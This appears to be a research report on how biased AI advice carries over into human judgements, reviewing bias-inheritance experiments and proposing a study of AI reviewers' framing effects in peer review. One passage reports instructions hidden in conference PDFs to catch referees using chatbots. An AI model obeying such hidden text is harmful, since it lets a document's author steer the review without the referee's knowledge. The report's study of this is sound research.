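A share of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a share of 1 means people became as biased as the AI. If the advice doesn't change how people read the case, the share equals the reliance weight. When the AI is more biased than people alone, a share above 1 means the joint bias exceeds the bias of either the AI or people alone. The shares below are this report's calculations from published averages.

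### How much of the bias reaches the decision

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants had the easy task of deciding whether an image contained more dark or light cells, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a disease. Some participants also saw recommendations from a fictitious AI. The AI was right about every image except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong. Each of the three experiments included ten of these images in the part with AI advice.

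Glickman and Sharot (2024) used several tasks in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one, 50 people judged whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, when the correct figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias and chose "more sad" 65% of the time. A new group then judged sets of faces, saw the network's answer for each set and could switch to it.

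In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by 25 percentage points. A third task used the popular image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from photographs of six people, before and after seeing these pictures.

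In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants. For each job, participants read five résumés and chose three people to interview. The researchers had matched the work histories for quality and indicated race through names and memberships of student and cultural organisations. They wrote the AI recommendations themselves. In the moderately biased condition, they copied preferences measured in real language models. For example, 83.5% of recommendations for high-status jobs favoured the White applicant when the alternative was Black. In the severely biased condition, every recommendation favoured the same group.

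| Experiment | What the figures measure | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 1 | Errors on the images the AI got wrong | 7% | 100% | 22% | 0.16 |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 2 | The same | 6% | 100% | 35% | 0.31 |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 3 | The same | 7% | 100% | 37% | 0.32 |
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | Sets judged more sad | 49.9% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 0.41 |
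| Glickman and Sharot, dots | Overestimate in percentage points | 0.6 | 25.0 | 2.7 | 0.08 |
| Glickman and Sharot, managers | White men chosen | 32.4% | 85% | 38.2% | 0.11 |
| Wilson and colleagues, severe bias | Favoured group chosen | about 50% | 100% | up to 90% | up to 0.8 |

In every row, people with the AI were more biased than people alone and less biased than the AI, as the weighted-average model predicts by default. The moderately biased hiring advice came closest to an exception. The trade publication HR Dive reported that participants' preferences matched the AI's in that case, which means a share of about 1. None of these experiments gives good evidence that people with the AI were more biased than the AI alone.

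The shares probably vary so much because people had more evidence to check the advice against in some tasks than in others. In Vicente and Matute's task, the right answer was visible on the screen, and people working alone rarely missed it. In Wilson and colleagues' study, the applicants were about equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation.

Judging a borderline paper is more like the hiring task. When a referee can't decide between a weak reject and a weak accept, the AI reviewer's slight bias toward confident wording could determine the recommendation. But participants in the hiring study had only four minutes per decision, and a referee who spends hours on a paper should find more to weigh against the AI review.

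Participants also varied widely around these averages. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, the error rate averaged 35% with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so some participants must have copied most of the AI's errors while many copied few. If referees vary as much, an average reliance weight of 0.3 would poorly predict what happens to any particular paper.

### Doctors with a skewed diagnostic model

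Most participants in these experiments were students and online volunteers, but *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model and some with predictions from a systematically biased one, such as a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older.

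Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, AI advice would make clinicians less accurate overall if more than about a fifth of the predictions were biased.

Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were X-rays with the regions that had influenced the model highlighted. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them, a difference that was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from a harm of 2.7 points to a benefit of 7.2). The explanations may have helped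 a little, but they didn't solve the problem.

These results show that professional expertise doesn't prevent harm from biased advice. But we can't tell from them what share of the bias the clinicians adopted, because accuracy across three diagnoses doesn't measure how far their judgements moved towards the AI's.

How advice is given may matter more than whether it is explained. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam and colleagues asked clinicians and members of the public whether to send medical help or the police to a man in a mental health crisis. Without AI, neither group's decisions depended on the man's race or religion. When a biased algorithm recommended the police more often for African American and Muslim men, both groups chose the police more often for those men. But when the algorithm only flagged a risk of violence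 and left the response to the participant, their decisions stayed unbiased.

This is encouraging for conferences such as AAAI, which removed ratings and recommendations from its AI reviews. But a referee can infer much more about the reviewer's opinion from a review full of praise than from a one-line flag. Information without a recommendation can also change people's impressions. *Unconscious Other’s Impression Changer* found that people who saw an AI's skewed estimates of someone's emotions came to view that person more positively or negatively to match, without noticing the change.

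### Bias that remains after the AI has gone

Vicente and Matute turned off the AI partway through their second experiment and asked everyone to continue alone. People who had received its advice still misclassified 18% of the images that it used to get wrong, while people who had never had it misclassified 5%. In the third experiment, people who had received the advice misclassified 33%, almost as many as when the AI was present. Participants also carried the bias over to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which the AI had never advised them. On average, they classified 3.7 of five such images in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used the AI.

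Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or that they may have learned the AI's mistaken rule. The results for the evenly divided images fit the second explanation better, since looking more carefully at those images wouldn't have revealed a right answer.

In the third experiment, practising without the AI did not make participants less likely to repeat its errors. Half of them classified 40 images alone before receiving any advice. They then repeated 37% of the AI's errors, the same proportion as participants who had its advice from the start. We can't conclude from this whether a referee should score a paper before reading an AI review of it, because these participants practised on different images from the ones the AI advised them on.

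In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people learned the network's bias gradually. The 56.3% in the table comes from the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer to the same faces. They chose "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4% in the last, which is three-quarters of the way from their starting point to the network's bias.

In the joint-shift formula, a change in people's own reading belongs to the term *d*, so this is good evidence that *d* can be positive. A rough calculation shows how much it contributed. When the network disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 32.7% of the time. If they were equally willing to switch in either direction, the proportion of final answers that were "more sad" was

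56.3 + 0.327 × (65.3 − 56.3) = 59.2%

The total shift from the unaided 49.9% was therefore about 9.3 points, of which 6.4 came from people's changed reading of the faces and 2.9 from switching. Counting only how often people switched to the AI's answer would have missed about two-thirds of its influence. Even so, the final answers were less biased than the network's.

People learned less from one another than from the network. Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with answers from other people, who chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and found no significant change in participants' own judgements. Participants also switched after only 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% when the answers came from the network. Part of the difference came from the label. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, the switching rate fell to 17%, and when they presented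 people's answers as the network's, it rose to 32%. So labelling advice as a machine's can make it more influential, although in Livaudais and Iourovitski's study of peer review, raters who knew that AI might be involved thought less of the reviews.

These experiments gave all their biased advice in a single session and did not follow participants over the weeks afterwards. Some evidence from medical practice comes from a case study by Kwong and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute (2026) cite in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Clinicians in that study unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, and had apparently guessed which criteria the model used.

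If something similar happens in peer review, referees could carry an AI reviewer's preferences into reviews they write alone. A referee who has read many chatbot assessments might start to treat a confident abstract as a sign of good work, which would increase their unaided framing effect, *a*. The face experiment may exaggerate this risk, because participants saw 300 answers to the same simple question. Papers vary much more, which should make an AI reviewer's preferences harder to learn.

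### When people follow advice selectively

People can also introduce bias themselves by following the AI's advice more readily when it agrees with what they already believe.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to estimate the risk posed by criminal defendants, with or without a score from a risk assessment algorithm. The score raised participants' estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for White defendants. Even participants who saw the score predicted less accurately than the algorithm.

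In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands comparing advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. People did not defer more to the algorithm in any of them. In one experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, a pattern the researchers call *selective adherence*.

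The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no such pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to detect childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

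Wilson and colleagues' results don't fit selective adherence either. Their participants followed recommendations that contradicted racial stereotypes about as closely as ones that agreed with them. Participants also took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations. Neither their scores nor their stated beliefs about race and status predicted how they responded to the AI. But participants who took the test before screening the résumés were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

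Selective adherence matters for peer review because it could produce bias even with an unbiased AI reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI's score for a paper is half a point above the referee's as often as it is half a point below, whoever wrote the paper. For a famous author, the referee gives a weight of 0.4 to the AI's higher scores and 0.2 to its lower ones. On average, this raises the final score by

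½ × 0.4 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 points

If the referee does the opposite for unknown authors, those authors' scores fall by 0.05, and the AI review has widened the gap between famous and unknown authors by 0.1 points. An audit of the AI reviewer would find nothing wrong, because the AI treated both groups identically.

The opposite can also happen if referees are suspicious of an AI review's praise for a famous laboratory but accept its criticisms. Wilson and colleagues say earlier findings are inconsistent on whether people amplify or mitigate an AI's bias. One study they cite, *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), found in a single experiment that some models reduced the bias of the people using them and others increased it.

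### What makes a bias visible

Participants' choices in the hiring study were as biased as the AI's when its bias was moderate, and slightly less biased than the AI's when its bias was severe. In a press release quoted by HR Dive, Wilson said that people went along with the AI "unless bias is obvious". The severely biased AI recommended only White or only non-White applicants from a list on one screen, so participants could see the pattern in a single decision.

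Professional experience doesn't seem to make a subtler bias easy to spot. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025), about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions, which suggests that correcting the AI is more reliable than expecting its overseers to compensate.

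AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study didn't know an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Those clinicians couldn't have known to look for such bias. To benefit from the highlighted X-rays, they would have had to realise that the highlighted region was irrelevant and that the model might make the same mistake with every patient of that age.

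Even people who notice an AI's errors often go on following it, and knowing roughly how often it is wrong doesn't tell them which recommendations to reject. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment of 2023, 81% of participants said they had detected mistakes in the AI's recommendations. In the first of their 2026 experiments, which used the same task, participants who were given no information about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and no other group's estimate was closer, but these participants repeated 29% of the AI's errors, more than any other group.

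Vicente and Matute (2026) mainly tested whether warnings make people less likely to repeat an AI's errors. In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong repeated 13% of its errors, and people who read that 80% were correct repeated 20%. This difference was not significant, but Vicente and Matute still recommend stating the error rate. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be biased cut the share of the AI's errors that people repeated from about 30% to 17%.

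The third experiment, which had 243 participants, was less encouraging. People who read the general warning repeated 32% of the AI's errors, those who didn't read it repeated 35%, and people working without the AI made the same mistakes 4% of the time. After the AI was turned off, the figures were 15%, 24% and 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias that remained, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group that had never used the AI. But the warned group didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so this is weak evidence that warnings work.

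People can also fail to notice the influence. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with dots, participants worked with an accurate algorithm as well as the biased one. They said the accurate one had influenced them more, although the researchers measured equal influence from both.

A framing effect in an AI review should be harder to notice than almost any of these biases. A participant who doubted the AI's advice about an image could look at the cells again, and an employer can compare the applicants on a list. But a referee usually has only one AI review of one version of the paper, and a score that is half a point too high looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

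Could a referee discover the bias by reading many AI reviews? Suppose that bold wording raises the AI's score by 0.5 points and the referee's own by 0.2, as in the earlier examples. The referee shares part of the bias, so only the remaining 0.3 points show up as disagreement. Suppose also that the gap between the AI's score and the referee's varies from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. With *n* papers, half bold and half cautious, the standard error of the difference between the two halves is

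2 × 1.5 / √n

For 0.3 points to be twice the standard error, *n* has to be 400. Few people referee that many papers in a decade, and the AI reviewer would have changed several times by then. The referee would also have to classify each paper as bold or cautious and record both scores.

An area chair sees more papers than a referee but usually hasn't read them as closely, so they have no independent score to compare with the AI's. The organisers of a large conference have enough reviews to detect a pattern in the AI's scores, but they would still need an audit with rewritten papers to show that the papers' wording caused it.

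If an AI review mentions the authors' famous laboratory or complains that an AI agent ran the experiments, the referee can see what may have influenced the review and decide whether to discount it. The influence of a paper's confident wording is usually harder to notice, because the AI reviewer can simply describe the evidence as strong.

Organisers could audit the AI reviewer and tell referees what they found, for example that it tends to score confidently worded papers higher. This would be more specific than Vicente and Matute's warnings, which didn't identify the images the AI got wrong. But referees would still have to judge how confidently a paper is worded and how much to subtract from the AI's score. Some would subtract too little, and others would penalise authors whose results justify their confidence.

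## The experiment that would answer the question

To measure how much of an AI reviewer's framing effect referees remove, researchers have to vary both a paper's wording and the referee's access to an AI review. The design below is this report's own proposal, but researchers have used nearly all of its parts separately.

### What to vary

The researchers would write two versions of each paper, one boldly worded and one plainly worded, that report the same science. They would randomly choose which version the referee reads and, separately, which version the AI reviewer reads. They would also randomize whether the referee sees the AI review before drafting their own, after drafting it, or not at all. This gives ten conditions rather than twelve, because the AI's version makes no difference to a referee who never sees the AI review.

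*First Impressions* (2026) crossed similar factors in an experiment on shopping. Participants saw a positive or negative AI summary of a product and positive or negative customer reviews, in either order. The researchers measured each source's influence by how much a participant's opinion changed immediately after seeing it. Researchers studying peer review could do the same by asking referees for a score at every stage.

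To make the copies, the researchers could have an LLM write each version independently from the same original, as Li and colleagues did. Their software sent damaged files back for repair and discarded those that the LLM couldn't fix. Since software can't detect whether a claim has become weaker, the paper's own authors should also confirm that both copies are accurate. This would largely answer the objection that the audits changed the science along with the wording.

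In ordinary joint review, the referee and the AI read the same file. If the bold version scores 0.29 points higher, we can't tell how much of the shift came from the referee's own reading and how much from the AI review. Suppose instead that every referee reads the plain copy, but some get an AI review of the bold copy and others get an AI review of the plain copy. Any average difference between the two groups must have come through the AI review.

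The reverse mismatch, which pairs a bold paper with an AI review of the plain copy, tests a possible remedy. A conference could rewrite every submission in plain language for its AI reviewer and give the referee the original.

With mismatched copies, the referee may realise that something is wrong if the AI review quotes a sentence that is worded differently in the referee's copy. In every condition, the AI reviewer should therefore point to sections and tables instead of quoting. This might make its reviews less persuasive than real ones.

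### Which comparison gives which quantity

In the table, score(bold, plain) means the average score from referees who read the bold copy with an AI review of the plain copy. The AI review includes a score.

| Quantity | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Unaided referee's shift (*a*) | score(bold, none) − score(plain, none) |
| AI reviewer's own shift (*b*) | AI's average score for the bold copy − its average for the plain copy |
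| Joint shift | score(bold, bold) − score(plain, plain) |
| Shift through the AI review alone | score(plain, bold) − score(plain, plain) |
| Shift through the referee's copy alone | score(bold, plain) − score(plain, plain) |
| Extra shift when both copies are bold | joint shift − the sum of the two shifts above |

These comparisons don't separate the reliance weight, *w*, from the change in how the referee reads, *d*. For that, the researchers can use the AI reviewer's inconsistency. They would run it several times on the same copy and give different referees different runs. If referees score the paper 0.3 points higher for every extra point in the AI's score, *w* is 0.3. The joint-shift formula then gives *d*:

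d = joint shift − (1 − w)a − wb

A run with a higher score usually has more positive comments too, so this *w* includes some influence from the AI's comments as well as its score. To isolate the score's influence, the researchers could raise or lower the displayed score by half a point and leave the comments unchanged.

The draft scores of referees who see the AI review after drafting their own provide a second estimate of *a*. But these drafts may differ from unaided reviews if referees expect an AI review to cover some issues for them. The researchers should therefore tell all referees that they may receive an AI review.

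### What the results could look like

The results below are invented. They use the earlier example, in which bold wording raises an unaided referee's score by 0.2 points and the AI reviewer's by 0.5.

| Pattern | Only the AI's copy is bold | Only the referee's copy is bold | Both are bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Dilution | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Inheritance | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
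| Compounding | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

*Correction* means that referees with an AI review respond less to bold wording than they would alone. In *dilution*, the referee passes on part of the AI's shift and keeps part of their own. In *inheritance*, the wording of the AI's copy determines nearly the whole shift. Dilution gradually turns into inheritance as *w* approaches 1. *Compounding* means that the joint shift exceeds the AI reviewer's own. In the example, a third of the joint shift appears only when both copies are bold, as we would expect if the AI's praise makes a confident abstract more convincing.

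A conference that looked only at the last column could draw the wrong conclusion. A joint shift of 0.47 could also consist of 0.15 from the AI's copy and 0.32 from the referee's, if having an AI review makes referees read less carefully. In that case, giving the AI a plain copy would leave a shift of 0.32 instead of 0.02.

These labels assume that the AI reviewer is more sensitive to the cue than the referee, but the referee may be more sensitive to a famous author's name. In that case, a joint shift between their individual shifts would mean that the AI review had partly corrected the referee.

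### How many papers it would take

The ICML 2026 trial by Kim and colleagues shows how much two referees' scores for the same paper differ. Across 940 papers, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference between the two policies was 0.138 points wide. The standard error is half the interval's width divided by 1.96:

0.069 / 1.96 ≈ 0.035

Multiplying by the square root of the number of papers gives the standard deviation of the differences:

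0.035 × √940 ≈ 1.08 points

Now suppose that each paper gets four reviews: one of each copy by an unaided referee, and one of each copy by a referee who also has an AI review of that copy. The first pair estimates *a* and the second estimates the joint shift. Each estimate is a difference between two reviews, so it has a standard deviation of about 1.08. The difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.08, or about 1.53. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need

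number of papers = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.53² / (difference to detect)²

This gives about 1,800 papers for a difference of 0.1 points and 460 for a difference of 0.2.

For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the steps of the scale are equal, no referees drop out, the four reviews are independent, and wording affects every paper equally. If the difference between the two framing effects varied across papers with a standard deviation of 0.5, the researchers would need about a tenth more papers. Some of the ICML figures average two or more reviews, so single reviews are probably noisier. The 1,800 papers cover only one timing of the AI review. Testing the other timing takes two more reviews per paper, since the unaided reviews can serve both comparisons.

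Referees may be even noisier elsewhere. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one referee's rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two.

The difference to detect could be smaller than 0.1. With *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5, *w* = 0.3 and *d* = 0, the joint shift exceeds the unaided one by 0.09 points on a ten-point scale, or about 0.05 on ICML's shorter scale. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 7,300 papers and 29,000 reviews, almost a third of the reviews that ICML collected for its whole main track. A study of 1,800 papers could therefore easily miss ordinary dilution.

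Compounding is easier to detect. In the example, it requires the joint shift to exceed the unaided one by at least 0.3 points, or 0.17 on ICML's scale, and about 660 papers would be enough to detect that difference. The researchers would also have to show that the joint shift exceeds the AI reviewer's own. They can measure the AI's shift almost exactly by running it many times, so detecting an excess of 0.1 points would take about 920 papers with two reviews each.

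The mismatched copies also make dilution practical to study. In the example, the shift through the AI review alone is 0.15 points, or 0.08 on ICML's scale. Detecting it takes about 1,300 papers with two reviews each, less than a tenth as many reviews as the comparison with unaided referees requires. This smaller experiment shows whether the AI's framing effect carries over to the referee's score, but not whether the referee would have been less biased alone.

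Showing referees the AI review after they draft their own could further reduce the number of papers needed, because the researchers can subtract each referee's draft score from their final one. In the anchoring trial by Liu and colleagues, 15 of the 54 referees who saw the corrected figure changed their overall score, nine by one point and six by two. If referees revised their scores to a similar extent after an AI review, about 320 papers would be enough to detect the same shift. But referees who have already committed to a score may give the AI review less weight, which would make the shift smaller and harder to detect.

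### What to record besides the score

The researchers should record which of the AI's criticisms appear in the referee's review. Some overlap is coincidence, because the referee and the AI can find the same real flaw. To estimate how much, the researchers can compare each referee's review with an AI review of the same paper that the referee never saw. If referees make 30% of the criticisms they were shown and 10% of those they weren't, the difference of 20 percentage points is a fair measure of copying.

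Planted flaws would show whether the AI review helps referees find real problems or distracts them. In the method Biswas and colleagues describe, an LLM plants an error by editing the source files of a published paper, software checks that the edited paper still compiles, and another LLM judges whether a review identifies the error. The AAAI-26 system found 63.9% of 783 flaws planted this way, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance.

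In the proposed experiment, the bold and plain copies would contain the same flaw. If the AI reviewer misses it more often in the bold copy, the researchers could check whether referees who read the AI's review of that copy also miss it, which would be an omission error caused by framing. Referees must be able to find some of the flaws unaided, or the AI review could not lower their detection rate. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

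The experiment also needs papers without planted flaws, to count false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used 45 flawed copies and 15 clean ones in each of two fields. Three LLMs from different companies judged whether a review had found the planted flaw, and they received the full paper when a verdict was uncertain. This recheck reversed only 2.7% of all verdicts. The same method could count commission errors, in which referees repeat an AI reviewer's false criticism.

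The website should log how long referees spend on the paper and on the AI review. If referees with an AI review spend less time on the paper, that would support the explanation that *d* is positive because their attention narrows. The log would also measure how much time the AI review saves, and saving time is the main reason to use one.

The area chair's decision matters most to the paper's authors, but it is hard to study because each decision requires a full set of reviews. For papers with about an even chance of acceptance, detecting a difference of five percentage points would take roughly 1,600 decisions in each condition. The researchers should choose mostly borderline papers, where a small shift in score is most likely to change the decision. As in the NeurIPS experiment, area chairs shouldn't know which reviews involved AI.

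### What could go wrong

If referees in the unaided group secretly consult chatbots, the two groups become more alike. Suppose 22.5% do so, the rate that ICML referees reported under the ban, and the chatbots affect their reviews as much as the official AI review would. The measured difference would shrink by 22.5%, and the researchers would need about 3,000 papers instead of 1,800. If the groups' AI use differed by only 13 percentage points, as Pangram's results for ICML suggest, they would need about 112,000 papers, several times as many as ICML received.

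A conference could try to catch these referees by hiding instructions in the PDFs, but the instructions might change the scores. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found such instructions in a NeurIPS submission and initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put them there. He withdrew the objection after finding them in a second paper. Supervised sessions on computers without chatbot access would be more reliable but would limit how long referees could spend on each paper.

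The mismatched copies help here too. In the comparison between AI reviews of the bold and plain copies, every referee has an AI review and reads the same version of the paper. A private chatbot could still reduce the official review's influence, but equally in both groups.

A referee who has read a preprint may remember the original wording, and anyone can find it with a web search. The AI reviewer may recognise the paper as well. The safest choice is to use manuscripts that their authors haven't posted online. The researchers should ask referees afterwards whether they recognised the paper, and decide before the experiment how to treat those who did.

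**Deception.** Referees who know that the study is about confident wording will look out for it. In Liu and colleagues' trial, participants thought they were testing animated figures in papers. The researchers asked whether participants suspected deception, then immediately explained the study's true purpose. They would have excluded anyone who refused to let them use the data for that purpose, but nobody refused. The proposed experiment could be more open by telling referees that some papers had been edited for research, without saying how. But the researchers would still have to conceal that an AI review might be of a different copy of the paper.

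Rewriting a live submission more cautiously could get it rejected, and rewriting it more boldly could give its authors an unfair advantage or attribute claims to them that they never made. An ethics board would have good reason to refuse this, even if the results would improve peer review. The experiment is much easier to justify if its reviews don't affect a real decision. Authors could volunteer manuscripts before submitting them, approve both copies, and receive the reviews as feedback. Volunteers may write better or more cautious papers than average, but random assignment would still make the comparison between the copies fair.

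### Three cheaper designs

Gans proposes that journals randomly give an AI report to neither, one or both of a paper's referees, and then compare how much the referees disagree. A journal could do this without rewriting any papers or knowing their true quality.

Such a journal could use Bhargava and colleagues' model to estimate *w*. If neither referee sees the AI review, the average squared difference between their scores is 2H, where H is the variance of one referee's error. If both see it, the AI's error affects both scores equally and cancels, leaving 2(1 − w)²H. The ratio of the second figure to the first is (1 − w)², so if this difference falls by about half, *w* is about 0.3, provided the AI review hasn't changed the quality of the referees' own reading.

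One very small study hints at a large fall in the spread of ratings. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who received the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original ICLR ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Taken literally, this implies a *w* of about 0.76. But the comparison covers only one paper, the two sets of ratings came from different people, and the original referees had also seen the authors' reply.

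Gans's design can't detect a framing effect, because a shift that both referees share cancels out along with the AI's error. If bold wording raises both scores by 0.29 points, the referees disagree no more than before. His design would estimate *w* well, and researchers could combine that estimate with audits of the AI reviewer to predict how much of its framing effect carries over into referees' scores. That prediction would assume that referees follow the AI as readily when framing has shifted its opinion as when it hasn't.

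A second option is to randomise what the AI reviewer reads in an official AI review programme. AAAI says that referees at AAAI-27 can see an AI review, without ratings, only after submitting their own. A later conference could give the AI reviewer the authors' text for a random half of the papers and a plain rewrite for the other half, while referees always read the authors' text. This would add little expense, since Biswas and colleagues put the cost of an AI review at under a dollar.

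With as many papers as AAAI-26 and scores as variable as ICML's, the conference could detect an average difference of about 0.03 points. At a reliance weight of 0.3, the rewriting would have to move the AI reviewer's verdict by only about 0.1 points to produce that difference. The organisers should first check that it moves the verdict this much, because neutral rewrites hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores in *When AI reviews science*. They should also tell authors about the experiment in advance, since an AI review of a plainer text could be harsher. This design wouldn't measure the referee's own framing effect, so it couldn't show whether the AI review makes referees more biased than they would be alone.

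The third option is a laboratory study with paid experts, which could include all ten conditions. The expense is the referees' time, for which Liu and colleagues paid $20 per half hour. At that rate, if a review takes three hours, the 7,300 reviews for the 1,800-paper comparison would cost about $880,000, and the 2,600 for the cheaper comparison of AI reviews about $310,000. Senior experts would charge more than the PhD students who were most of the participants in that trial. By comparison, Li and colleagues spent $29,166 on 4,080 rewritten papers and more than 42,000 AI reviews.

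Finding enough experts may be harder than paying them. King and Worthington had 134 reviews by well-paid experts, about a twentieth of what even the cheaper comparison needs. The researchers could use fewer papers and more referees for each, but the results would then depend heavily on which papers they chose.

A laboratory study would also lack the pressures of a real conference. Its referees have no other papers to finish and no area chair to answer to, and they know they are being studied, a limitation that Livaudais and Iourovitski acknowledge in their own study. They may check the AI review more carefully than a tired volunteer would the night before a deadline. If so, the study would underestimate the framing effect on real decisions.
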